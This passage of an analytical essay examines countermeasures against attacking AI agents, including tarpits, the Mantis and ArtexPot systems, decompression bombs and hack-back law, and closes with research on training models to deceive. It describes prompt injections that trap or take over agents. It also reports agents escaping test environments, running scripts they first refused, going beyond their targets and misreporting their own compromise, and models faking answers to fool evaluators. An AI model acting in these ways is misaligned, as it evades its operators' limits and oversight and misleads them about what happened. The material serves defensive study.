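A confined countermeasure would have burdened the researcher, mostly by wasting time and money on a failed test. That seems fair, since the researcher chose to run the agent and could stop it. If the predictable credential had been a honeytoken, its first use could have alerted WorkOS five days earlier.

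False answers would have protected the data but could have hidden the escape. An agent that "stole" invented customer records would have reported a success, and the researcher might have taken it for a result from the test environment. A refusal that named WorkOS would have been more useful, because anyone reading the log would have seen that the agent was outside the test environment. The note that Krämer and colleagues rejected for flood victims makes more sense here, since an agent reads each reply and usually records it.

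However, the operator may not be watching. Check Point studied the databases of exposed ARTEX installations, and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that one criminal campaign produced 400,791 agent messages from 292 goals without further instructions. That is nearly 1,400 messages per goal, so the operator could easily miss a warning in one of them.

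A warning might not stop the agent either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in July 2026 apparently kept pursuing its assigned task. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also left their test environments and broken into outside organisations. Defenders should therefore expect to meet more agents whose operators don't know where they are.

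### How much each mistake costs

The harm to honest clients depends on how often a defence misjudges them and how severe each mistake is. Suppose a website has 100,000 honest visitors a day and wrongly suspects 0.1 per cent of them, or 100 people. The following table gives illustrative figures for the burden each response places on them.

| Response | Cost to each person | Total for 100 people | Would the person notice? |
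|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay or puzzle | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | Yes |
| Temporary block | 15 minutes | 25 hours | Yes |
| False answer | One false belief | 100 false beliefs, plus any that spread | Usually not |
| Shadow copy | Two lost forms a day for three days | 600 lost forms | Usually not |

Mistakenly blocking an honest user wastes 90 times as much of their time as mistakenly delaying them, so mistaken blocks would have to be 90 times rarer to waste no more time overall. An endless tarpit such as Endlessh is closer to the block, because an honest user never gets the real service, although they can at least see that nothing is happening.

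No similar ratio exists for a false answer, because the burden it creates depends on its subject and on what the person does with it. The burden of a shadow copy grows until somebody discovers the mistake, and the person best placed to discover it may not, because the imitation is convincing.

A defender can therefore use a short delay on weak evidence, such as a burst of failed requests. False answers and shadow copies need much stronger evidence, preferably the use of something that honest clients should have no way of obtaining. Even this evidence can be misleading, as when Ghifiardi's legitimate agent picked up a planted key. In the example, checking the shadow copy's records for real customers every day would reduce the three days to one and the lost forms from 600 to 200, and the company could still recover those 200 from the copy.

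## Replies that take effect on the attacker's own machine

A server's reply goes only to the client that opened the connection, but the connection doesn't limit what the reply can do once it arrives. If the reply contains a program and the client runs it, the program can read the client's files, use its network and keep running after the connection closes. Like a tarpit, this kind of countermeasure targets only clients that connect to it, but it can do as much damage as any other break-in.

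Such replies are easier to use against LLM agents than against simple scanners, because an agent can act on what it reads by running commands on the computer it works from.

### Mantis and its two modes

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe a system called Mantis that can either waste an attacking agent's time or take over the computer it runs on. Both modes begin in the same way:

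1. The defender adds a decoy service to a real machine. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in anonymously, and another is a web login page with a deliberate flaw.
2. When a client exploits the decoy's weakness, Mantis takes this as confirmation that the client is hostile.
3. Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's next reply. A person reading the reply in a terminal or browser doesn't see the instruction, but an agent reads the raw text and does.

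Besides confirming hostile intent, waiting for the break-in helps because agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress towards their goal.

In the tarpit mode, the instruction sends the agent to a file server with an endless tree of directories. Each time the agent opens a directory, Mantis generates more inside it, with tempting names such as "credentials_dump", and repeats the message that the data the agent needs must be somewhere in the tree. In the experiments, every agent kept going deeper, looking for a file that didn't exist.

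In the counterstrike mode, the instruction causes the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. The defender could then gather information about the attacker, seize the machine or use it to enter the attacker's network.

The two modes use the same decoys and channel, and the defender chooses between them with a setting. The directory tree meets all three conditions for a confined countermeasure, since it uses up only the rounds and tokens the agent spends on it. The counterstrike meets only the condition that the other side must make a request. It takes control of a machine outside the defender's systems through a new connection that can stay open after the agent leaves the decoy.

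### Results on models from 2024

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates "very easy". Each had a badly protected service that an agent could normally exploit within a few steps. Three attack programs, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had up to 30 rounds to break in and copy a secret file. The researchers ran every combination of attacker, target, decoy and mode ten times.

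The defender won a run only if the attacker failed to get the secret and Mantis also achieved its own aim. In the tarpit mode, this meant keeping the agent in the tree until its rounds ran out. Mantis succeeded in about 95.4 per cent of runs overall, according to Pasquini and colleagues. Adding up their results for the main combinations gives the following totals:

| Defence | Runs | Mantis achieved its aim | Attacker got the secret |
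|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | – | 134 |
| Directory tree, file-server decoy | 150 | 143 | 5 |
| Taking control, file-server decoy | 150 | 148 | 0 |
| Taking control, login-page decoy | 150 | About 135 | 6 |

With the same decoy, taking control of the agent's computer was slightly more reliable than using the directory tree. Taking control requires only one mistake by the agent, but the tree has to keep the agent occupied for the rest of the attack.

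The targets were deliberately easy, so that a failed attack was probably due to Mantis and not to the agent's lack of skill. Even without a defence, the best attack program failed all five attempts on each of two harder machines. Easy targets also make the defender's job harder, because the agent can reach the real weakness quickly. But the file-server decoy was even easier, and agents typically fell for it within four or five rounds and usually never reached the real service. When an agent failed to exploit the login page after a few attempts, it sometimes moved on to the real weakness and succeeded.

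The result comes from agents built on 2024 models, and Pasquini and colleagues expected attackers to adapt. An attacker could tell the agent to avoid known decoys or filter out the planted instructions. The attacker could also run the agent in a sandbox, which would leave the defender in control of very little. Partly for this reason, and partly because hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, they considered the directory tree the more widely usable mode. They ran their own experiments on isolated virtual machines.

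### What the directory tree costs an attacker

Mantis can make the directory tree more expensive for the attacker by returning thousands of directories at a time. Model providers charge by the token, a short fragment of text. If a listing has 5,000 lines of 25 tokens each, the agent's model has to read 125,000 tokens, close to the 128,000 that GPT-4o could take in at once. At an assumed price of $2.50 per million tokens, each listing costs the attacker about 31 cents. Sending the listing, which is roughly 300 kilobytes, costs the defender almost nothing.

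The actual cost depends on how the attack program manages its memory. The version of PentestGPT in the experiment put the results of several recent actions into every new prompt, so its operator paid for the same listing repeatedly. AutoPenAgent summarised what it had read. HackingBuddyGPT cut off anything beyond a fixed length, so it cost the least to run in the trap.

The defender can also waste resources other than tokens. Pasquini and colleagues suggest making the agent crack passwords that Mantis has generated at random, to use up processor time, or scan imaginary machines, to use up bandwidth. Password cracking is similar to a proof-of-work puzzle, because the work stays on the computer where the agent runs. Scanning is riskier, because an imaginary machine's address may belong to a bystander.

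### ArtexPot

In November 2026, NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, published *ArtexPot*, a set of traps for ARTEX. The project page describes them as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back".

ArtexPot has seven decoy web services that offer things an attacking agent wants, such as source code, backups or working credentials. David (2026) explains in *ARTEX Honeypots* that an agent handling the bait in the normal way ends up running NebuSec's code. Some traps exploit a flaw in one of the agent's tools, and others use files that can run code when a program opens them. In the remaining traps, the agent recognised that running an unfamiliar program was risky but ran it anyway because the reward for doing so was real.

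NebuSec tested each of the first six decoys against an unmodified copy of ARTEX, three times with each of two language models. It counted a run as a success only if its code started and four further programs that NebuSec then sent also worked. The Japanese technology site @IT reports success in all 18 runs with a DeepSeek model and 15 of the 18 with GPT-5.6. The difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Most successes took less than three minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

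NebuSec built the seventh decoy after seeing these results, and that decoy worked in all eight of its runs. The researchers watched each run for six to ten minutes, and no agent noticed that its own system had been taken over.

Plain instructions were much less successful. NebuSec planted eight direct prompt injections. The agent downloaded seven of the files they pointed to but ran none, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). Seventeen attempts to inject commands into the agent's tools also failed.

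The contrast with Mantis, which depends on such instructions, suggests that newer models are better at refusing them, but the prompts, agents and decoys were all different. There were also only eight attempts. Even with a true success rate of 31 per cent, all eight would fail about one time in 20.

A test by the Danish security company Baldur gives another reason for caution. The agent, ARTEX, used the model GLM-5.3 and at first refused to run a script from the target. It ran the script after the server returned misleading error messages that made doing so look like ordinary troubleshooting. This gave Baldur control of the agent's container, an isolated part of a computer in which a program runs with its own files. This was a single run, but it shows that an agent may later run a script it first refused.

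Baldur had also made ARTEX attack itself by giving it a subdomain that appeared to belong to the target but led back to the machine running ARTEX (Joensen, 2026, *ARTEX, go hack yourself*). The agent began building tools to scan the subdomain and wasted tokens on the attempt. Joensen points out that the same confusion can happen by accident in an authorised test, when an old subdomain now belongs to a different company.

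### Why ARTEX was so exposed

ARTEX made these attacks more valuable because, in the version NebuSec tested, its agents ran commands with full administrator rights in the same container that stored the operator's passwords and the keys to the language model. Neither NebuSec nor Baldur showed that they could escape the container into the host computer, so the damage they demonstrated is limited to the operator's credentials and the records of the attack.

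The container's design also allowed one agent to make a mistake that another had avoided. ARTEX runs several agents in parallel, and they don't share warnings as they work. In one case, an agent opened a file that another had already recorded as dangerous. ARTEX sometimes reported the takeover of its own container as a weakness in the target, so an operator reading the report would have believed that the attack was going well.

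The Hacker News reports that Café Security Research examined ARTEX's code without running it and found that the program skips approval for every agent, so nobody had to approve the dangerous step. ARTEX also checks the limits of an operation only against its own records, not against the commands that agents run. In 6 of NebuSec's 36 runs, agents went outside the assigned target, for instance by trying to log in to ARTEX's own database or contacting real outside domains.

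The 33 successes don't show how many criminals' agents a defender would catch, because NebuSec chose the decoys and gave the two models different tasks. But the conditions were fairly close to those of real attacks. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined, and one of NebuSec's two models belonged to that family. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to the UK's NCSC, agents of this kind interact with almost everything they find. They are therefore quite likely to touch a trap.

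Attackers can fix most of the problem without a better language model. NebuSec recommends that legitimate developers open files from a target in a disposable sandbox with no passwords and limited network access, and this would protect criminals equally well. A trap's code could still run, but the sandbox would contain nothing worth stealing.

### Five sessions outside the laboratory

NebuSec had also been running a version of ArtexPot on its public website since 15 November. On 30 November, it recorded visits from ARTEX and from another attack framework that it couldn't identify. @IT reports that the honeypot gained remote control in five verified sessions, two on ARTEX and three on the unidentified framework.

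These sessions show less than the laboratory runs. The code had only ordinary user rights, not full control of the container. NebuSec couldn't determine which of the agent's actions had started the code, and didn't confirm any access to the underlying computers.

The visits came two days after NebuSec published its report, so some of the visitors may have been curious readers or researchers testing the trap. A criminal has no obvious reason to attack the website of a company that has just announced a trap there. Five sessions show that the method can work on agents NebuSec didn't set up, but they provide little evidence of how well it works on criminals.

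David writes that NebuSec designed the public honeypot to collect basic information and disconnect. The company chose that limit; once its code was running on the other machine, nothing in the connection prevented the code from copying the stored passwords or deleting files. A tarpit's design limits both whom it affects and what it can do to them, whereas ArtexPot's design limits only whom it reaches, and what it does to them depends on the defender's restraint.

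Restraint is especially important because the passwords may not belong to the attacker. In the key-stealing campaign that Amazon detected, a defender who copied everything in ARTEX's container would have held earlier victims' credentials. The defender could use them to warn the owners, but would also have to keep them safe.

### Decompression bombs and documents that call home

Some replies affect the attacker's machine without giving the defender control of it. One example is a decompression bomb, a small compressed file that expands to a much larger size. Websites often compress their pages, and browsers and crawlers expand them automatically. The usual compression method can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000, so a 10-megabyte reply can become 10 gigabytes in the client's memory.

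A well-written crawler limits how far it will expand a compressed page and discards a decompression bomb when it reaches the limit. A crawler without a limit may crash, and if it uses up the computer's memory, other programs may crash too. Such crashes would be a minor nuisance on a criminal's own laptop, but on a hijacked server they could take down the owner's website.

Whether a bomb's effects stay within the interaction depends on the client's settings, which the defender can't see. Requesting a page commits some of the client's memory to the interaction, but not the memory that unrelated programs are using. LaBrea avoids this uncertainty because it makes a client hold only a small record of each connection.

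A decoy document can alert the defender when somebody opens it. The document might contain a link to an image on the defender's server, which the word processor loads automatically. The request reveals the reader's internet address and the time, roughly what any website collects from a visitor. Unlike the spyware in the Georgian government's bait file, the link doesn't search the computer or switch on a camera.

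The main problem with such a document is that it can reach people other than the thief. The thief may sell it, or a police officer may open a copy found on the thief's computer, and each new reader's machine will contact the defender. In a narrow sense the reader starts each exchange, but without knowing it. The reader's network address is also weak evidence of who stole the document, since the reader may not be the thief or may use a proxy. A careful thief can open the document on a computer with no internet connection, and an agent that extracts only the text may never load the image.

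The following table puts these replies in order of how far they reach into the client's machine.

| Reply | Effect on the client's machine | What can outlast the exchange | Confined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis's directory tree | The agent reads useless text | A bill and a mistaken belief | Yes |
| Document that calls home | It reveals its address | More reports whenever someone opens a copy | No |
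| Decompression bomb | Its memory or disk fills up | Crashed programs or a full disk | Only if the client limits the size |
| Subdomain that leads ARTEX to itself | The agent attacks its own system | Any damage the agent does there | Only if the agent does no damage |
| Mantis's counterstrike and ArtexPot | It runs the defender's commands | Whatever the defender chooses | No |

Context bombs, which make the attacker's model refuse to continue, belong near the directory tree. They can end an attack but don't run anything on the attacker's computer.

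### Where the law draws the line

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also prohibits knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable, so it can cover a crash as well as a deleted file. The act protects almost every computer connected to the internet. It has an exception for lawful investigations by police and intelligence agencies, but none for a victim who retaliates.

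The Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) also tells organisations not to access or damage a system that appears to be involved in an attack. It warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that the system may belong to another victim.

A tarpit or an endless directory tree is easy to justify under the CFAA, because the server is only answering slowly or at length. Taking control of the attacker's computer is much harder to justify, because the defender gains access that the computer's owner never knowingly gave. The legal status of a decompression bomb is less certain. The defender sends only data, but the data is meant to exhaust the receiving machine, and a court could regard the resulting crash as intentional damage.

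Congress drew a similar distinction in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed private organisations to take defensive measures on their own systems. The Act's definition of a defensive measure excluded anything that, without consent, destroyed or substantially harmed someone else's system or gave unauthorised access to it.

Some members of Congress wanted to give victims more freedom. Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017, and Graves introduced a new version in 2019. The bills treated two kinds of countermeasure differently:

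- They would have exempted documents that call home from the CFAA if an intruder had copied them from the defender's computer. The document could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or open a back door.
- They would have given defenders who broke into an attacker's computer a defence against criminal charges, if the purpose was to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. Defenders had to notify the FBI first, could not destroy other people's data and could still face civil lawsuits.

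Neither bill got out of committee. Even if one had become law, it probably wouldn't have allowed an automatic counterstrike like Mantis's, which takes control within minutes of the agent's arrival and leaves no time to notify anybody about a particular attacker.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access. Another offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether intentionally or recklessly. The word "cause" may cover a defender who plants a file, even if the defender doesn't type the command that runs it on the attacker's computer.

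In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the US president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, reviving the letters of marque that governments once gave to privateers. The bill would not give victims without a licence a right to strike back. In December 2025, the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. That work is different from taking over an attacker's computer. When NebuSec released ArtexPot in November 2026, it still warned that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions, as David notes.

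### Has the attacker agreed to it?

Both the American and British laws depend on authorisation, which is hard to judge for a trap like ArtexPot. The attacker's agent comes to the defender, takes a file without permission and runs it, so the defender doesn't break into the attacker's computer. The defender can argue that the agent's actions authorise whatever the file does.

The argument has some force. People normally authorise a program by choosing to run it, and nobody sent the file to the attacker or asked for it to be opened. The operator also chose an agent that doesn't ask for approval and gave it permission to run commands on the computer. If the agent then runs whatever it finds on a stranger's server, it seems odd to say that the stranger broke in.

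However, the same argument would excuse much ordinary crime. A person who opens an infected email attachment also chooses to run a program, and nobody thinks this authorises the sender to take over the computer. The victim may have agreed to open an invoice, for example, but the sender lied about what the file was. ArtexPot's bait relies on the same kind of lie, so an agent that opens what looks like a backup has agreed, at most, to read a backup.

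The attacker's guilt is a good moral reason to care less about their computer than about an innocent email recipient's, but it doesn't mean that the attacker has authorised the defender to affect it. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a man who had broken into an empty farmhouse to steal and was shot by a gun that the owners had rigged to a bedroom door. Opening the door did not make the shooting lawful. The case concerned serious injury to a person, so it doesn't settle what an owner may do to a burglar's laptop, but it shows that a trespasser doesn't lose all legal protection.

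The claim of consent is more convincing when the client's software does only what it would do with an honest reply. A word processor that loads an image from a stolen document is working as its maker intended, and anyone can turn the feature off. The defender still benefits from the thief's ignorance, but gets only the information that the software sends to any server. By contrast, no operator sets up an agent so that its target can take control of it, so the American bills' distinction between reporting an address and opening a back door seems sensible.

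Even if running a file counts as consent, the consent must come from somebody entitled to decide what happens on the computer, as the British act requires. An attacker on a hijacked server has no authority over it, so can't authorise a defender to take control of it. A defender therefore can't rely on consent from an agent that may be running on a stranger's machine.

Such replies could also affect authorised testers. ARTEX's author says he intended it only for authorised tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Censys counted 1,465 machines with exposed consoles and found other tools or software that it classes as threats on only 155 of them, so some of the rest may belong to testers. If one client's honeypot took control of a tester's computer, that client could see confidential reports about the tester's other clients. The researcher behind the WorkOS incident would have run the same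 risk.

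## Are these countermeasures exceptions to target-agnosticism?

A tarpit seems as target-agnostic as an exploit, since LaBrea responds the same way to a worm, a search engine and a colleague's laptop. If it is an exception to the general claim about harmful capabilities, it must be because nobody has to choose a target for it.

### The case for an exception

Like the definition of a confined countermeasure, the case for an exception is new and does not come from the literature.

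Suppose a criminal steals two programs from a defender, an exploit for a web server and a copy of LaBrea, and wants to harm a particular hospital. The exploit will work on any of the hospital's servers that has the flaw. LaBrea is almost useless to him because it cannot contact the hospital, and the hospital's computers have no reason to connect to it.

A tarpit also doesn't require its administrator to know who is hostile. Even if the administrator is wrong about every visitor, a tarpit on unused addresses can harm only those who connect to it and those whose addresses an attacker has forged. An administrator who strikes back, by contrast, has to be right about the address, its owner and the evidence every time.

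Finally, the initiator can leave. A client with a time limit loses only the time it spent on the exchange, so the harm is small even if the client is innocent.

If all this is right, a tarpit is fairly safe even when its owner is careless or malicious. The safety of an exploit, by contrast, depends entirely on its owner.

### Mines and spring guns

An anti-personnel mine also affects only those who come to it. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 defines one as a mine designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The mine stays where it is laid, and the soldier who lays it makes no judgement about the person who will step on it.

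Few people regard this as discrimination. The treaty's preamble cites the principle that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants. *Landmine Monitor* (2023), the annual report of the campaign against mines, calls mines "victim-activated and indiscriminate", because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier. Norwegian People's Aid's *Anti-Personnel Landmines and Anti-Vehicle Mines* adds that no human controls the force once a mine is active.

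The casualty figures support them. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the treaty banning mines binds 162 countries, but that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. They cited regional security, which is an argument about military need, not about whether mines discriminate.

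The treaty's treatment of Claymores, which are mines that fire fragments in one direction, is especially hard to reconcile with the case for an exception. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2003) explains that the treaty permits a Claymore when a soldier sets it off by command and prohibits it when a tripwire does. The explosive and the fragments are the same in both cases, but the permitted version depends on a soldier's judgement, which is scoping by policy, while the victim's position sets off the banned one.

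English courts faced a similar question about spring guns, which landowners rigged to fire when an intruder touched a wire. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man gathering nuts in somebody else's wood trod on a wire, and the gun wounded him. He knew the owner had set guns there, and he lost his case, according to the later decision *Johnson v. Patterson*.

Eight years later, the court in *Bird v Holbrook* considered a man who had set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves stole flowers and roots worth £20. The gun shot someone who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. The injured man won because he had received no warning, and under the common law of the time a trespasser's claim depended on whether the owner had given notice. One judge, Burrough, went further and said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

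American courts later built on that principle. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the farmhouse case, the majority of the Supreme Court of Iowa quoted a legal treatise which says that an owner may not install a deadly device against intruders he would have no right to shoot in person. Posting a warning doesn't give him that right. The opinion also lists earlier victims of spring guns, including a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

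Iowa had no statute on the subject at the time. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) now makes it a crime to set a trap for people if the trap can cause serious injury, and doesn't mention whether the injured person was trespassing.

The mines and the guns refute part of the case for an exception. A device that affects only the people who trigger it selects them by where they go, which is a poor guide to whether they are enemies, thieves or people looking for a peafowl.

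### What separates a tarpit from a mine

Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, asked what the Iowa decision means for security robots, so comparing spring guns with automated defences is not new. Extending the comparison to tarpits has no such precedent.

The principle about what an owner could do in person gives a sensible first answer. A receptionist is allowed to keep a suspicious visitor waiting, ask him to fill in a long form or tell him that the director is away. These correspond roughly to a tarpit, a puzzle and a deceptive response. She is not allowed to take his phone and read his messages, which is closer to what ArtexPot does.

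Four features might explain why the receptionist's methods seem acceptable and the spring gun does not:

| | Anti-personnel mine | Spring gun | Tarpit | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or maiming | Death or serious injury | Usually lost time | Depends on the subject |
| Warning | Signs and fences, if the state follows the treaty | Sometimes | Usually none | None |
| Reversibility | None | None | The client recovers everything except time | Only if the person learns the truth |
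| Exit | Too late once it explodes | Too late once it fires | At any time, if the client has a time limit | Only if the person becomes suspicious |

A warning can't be what makes a tarpit more acceptable than a minefield if most tarpits don't give one. LaBrea and most honeypots hide what they are, whereas the Ottawa Convention requires states to mark and fence mined areas until they have removed the mines. A tarpit's owner could easily give notice, though, and in the Tularosa study a warning about decoys actually hindered attackers.

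Exit and reversibility do count in the tarpit's favour. Its harm builds up gradually and the client can stop it at any point, whereas a mine does all its harm in an instant, before the victim can react.

Both still depend on severity. If a hospital's alarm system tries to report a patient's falling oxygen level but somebody has mistyped the address, the message may go to a tarpit. The system may time out after a minute with no harm to itself, but that minute may matter a great deal to the patient. The tarpit's owner can't know this, because an alarm and a worm's scan can begin with the same connection request.

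So a tarpit differs from a mine mainly in the severity of its effects. If 84 of every 100 clients in a tarpit were innocent, it would be badly placed, but nobody would propose a treaty against it. A tarpit is no better than a mine at recognising an enemy, but it is acceptable because its mistakes usually do little harm.

### The same mechanism used as an attack

On an unused address, a tarpit mostly meets scanners. On an address that people need, it becomes a denial of service.

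Suppose an attacker gains control of a server that distributes security updates and makes it send one byte every few seconds. Each computer that asks for an update starts the exchange itself, the server acts only through its replies, and a computer with a time limit can disconnect. None of this helps the computer's owner, because the computer still has no update and nowhere else to get one.

An attacker can also make people start an exchange they never wanted. A web page can contain an image whose address leads to a tarpit, and every visitor's browser will connect to the tarpit automatically. The criminal who stole LaBrea could harm the hospital after all if he altered a page that its staff used every day.

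A fake login page is an even clearer case. A honeypot may imitate a company's login page and record the passwords an intruder tries, so its operator learns which passwords have leaked. A phishing page could run identical code, but its victims arrive through a link in a deceptive email and give the phisher passwords that were still secret.

Japanese courts have considered a real case of a website that used its visitors' processors. The Coinhive service let website owners earn money by making visitors' browsers mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Mining consists of repeated calculations, much like those in a hash puzzle, for which the currency's network pays a reward. The website's owner received 70 per cent of the reward, and Coinhive kept the rest.

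The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning a method of determining whether a program code falls under…* (2022) describes how the operator of a website about computer-sung music installed the mining code in September 2017. He didn't ask visitors for permission or tell them about the mining, which stopped when they left the site. Prosecutors charged him with storing a program that gives computers unauthorised commands. The trial court acquitted him, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the acquittal and fined him 100,000 yen.

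The Supreme Court asked whether the program did something ordinary users wouldn't expect, and whether it was socially unacceptable. It found that users wouldn't expect the program's behavior, because few people at the time knew that a website could mine on their computers. But it didn't find the program socially unacceptable, because the code slowed visitors' computers too little for them to notice, and its effect was similar to that of advertising programs, which people already tolerated as a way of paying for websites. The court therefore restored the acquittal.

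Coinhive meets the three conditions for a confined countermeasure about as well as a proof-of-work puzzle does. The visitor asks for the page, the visitor's own browser does the computing, and the work ends when the visitor leaves. But the website was not defending itself. The conditions limit how a program acts but not what it is used for, so a program that meets them is a defence only if the person using it is already defending something.

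The similarity also works in the other direction. In an email, the Free Software Foundation complained that Anubis, the puzzle that many websites use against AI crawlers, "acts like malware". Anubis makes the visitor's computer do useless calculations, which can keep one processor fully busy for anywhere from under a second to over a minute. By comparison, the Japanese operator set Coinhive's limit on processor use to 0.5. If this meant half of one processor, a ten-minute visit would have used the equivalent of five minutes at full power.

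Anubis can therefore demand less computing than Coinhive did, and it protects the site that the visitor wants to use. These are good reasons to prefer it, but they concern the amount and purpose of the work, not the visitor's position in the exchange, which is the same in both cases.

### A skill that outlives its placement

LaBrea does only one thing, so someone who wants to misuse it has to install it in a harmful place. A language model that has learned to deceive intruders may also be able to deceive other people. For example, a copy of AgentSnare's small model could keep writing false replies for a new owner.

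Training a model to deceive attackers may also change how it treats everyone else. The most relevant experiment is in *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), which concerns open-weight models. Developers publish these models for anyone to alter, and people routinely strip out their refusals. Russinovich trained models to behave normally until someone removes the refusals, and then to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a serious mistake.

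A test with a harmless marker phrase showed that training can tie a behaviour closely to a condition. One model produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of its replies before its refusals were removed and in 99.98 per cent afterwards. In the main experiment, seven of the eight models met the success criteria Russinovich had set in advance. After the attack, between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers to dangerous requests contained a mistake that, according to a judging model, would make the procedure fail.

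However, the deception spread beyond the chemical and biological hazards Russinovich trained it on, so the altered models gave flawed instructions for other kinds of harm too. This may be welcome, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, also became less reliable on legitimate questions about laboratory procedures. Its rate of specific wrong answers rose by about five percentage points even without tampering. The effect was much smaller across the seven models given this test, with correct answers falling by about one point before an attack and three points after it.

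Russinovich also acknowledges that innocent people who use an altered copy may receive confident falsehoods. The countermeasure is aimed at the person who removes the refusals, but it also affects anyone who uses the copy afterwards. A false instruction can be more dangerous than a true one. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9 per cent of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3 per cent of the undefended models' wrong answers.

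Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained models to mislead users on chosen topics. The models stayed accurate on other topics, but they also began to produce hate speech and stereotypes.
- *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models. When offered a choice between refusing a harmful request, obeying it and faking an answer, many chose to fake. This tendency showed no relationship with how readily the same models lied in general.
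- *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) discusses an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained models to deceive when a trigger was present. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of it taught the models to hide the deception better.

So deception can stay mostly within the conditions a developer chooses, but it can also spread beyond them, and it may then be hard to remove. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to mislead intruders, like AgentSnare's, also misleads ordinary users.

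Even a model that deceives only people who make harmful requests can deceive safety testers, who make such requests to find out whether a model will comply. In the *Strategic Dishonesty* experiments, every automated judge that examined only the model's output mistook the fake answers for successful attacks. A method that examined the model's internal activity could reliably detect the deception. Testers can therefore protect themselves only if they have access to the model's internals.

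Defensive training shouldn't be blamed for creating the skill, though, because anyone who wants a model to deceive people can use one without that training. In the same study, even models well below the most advanced could write convincing fake answers when told to, and more capable models did it better. AgentSnare's small model learned from a larger one that could already invent the decoys.

### Capability, mechanism and deployment

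The best reply to the objections about inversion and skill is to limit the exception, which can hold for a deployed mechanism without holding for the capability behind it. Neither this distinction nor the case it is meant to defend is supported here by a published source.

A capability is something a person or program can do, such as keep a client waiting. A mechanism is a particular program or device that does it, with its own trigger and limits. A deployment is that mechanism in a particular place, with particular settings, where only some people will encounter it.

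| Capability | Mechanism | Deployment that mostly meets attackers | Deployment that mostly meets innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a client waiting | LaBrea | Unused addresses | The address of a server that people need |
| Making a client compute | Script with a hash puzzle | An overloaded service, during an attack | A page that mines for its owner |
| Collecting passwords | Imitation login page | A server nobody has reason to visit | A link in a deceptive email |
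| Writing believable falsehoods | Language model that imitates a server | A decoy machine | A public help service |

All the capabilities in the table are target-agnostic, though the mechanisms are a little more limited. LaBrea can't initiate contact with a victim, so an attacker who wants to use it has to bring the victim to it or put it where the victim will encounter it. This makes LaBrea harder to misuse than an exploit, but it still can't distinguish attackers from anyone else. Whether it mostly holds attackers depends entirely on how it is deployed.

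The Claymore illustrates the difference between a capability and a mechanism. Either a tripwire or a soldier's switch can set off the same explosive, and the treaty bans only the tripwire. The treaty does not require an explosive that harms only combatants.

Confined countermeasures are therefore not exceptions to the claim that harmful capabilities are target-agnostic. They are exceptions to the stronger claim that only a rule or judgement at the moment of use can limit whom such a capability affects. For example, a tarpit on an unused address needs no such judgement when a client arrives.

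### Is placement a policy under another name?

However, somebody has to choose the tarpit's unused address, and that choice is a judgement about whom the tarpit should affect. If placement is just a policy that the defender adopts earlier, the tarpit may not be an exception to target-agnosticism.

The spring-gun cases support this objection. *Katko v. Briney* treated the owners as responsible for the shot, although they were miles away when the gun fired. The Supreme Court of Iowa quoted an earlier decision that said setting up such an injury is no more justified than holding the gun and firing it. Even the dissenting judge, Larson, wanted the outcome to depend on what the owners had intended when they set the gun. Neither opinion attributed the decision to shoot to the man who opened the door.

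Placement is a policy in this sense, and a defender who puts a tarpit in the wrong place can't blame the client for connecting. But placing a tarpit differs in practice from applying a rule to each client.

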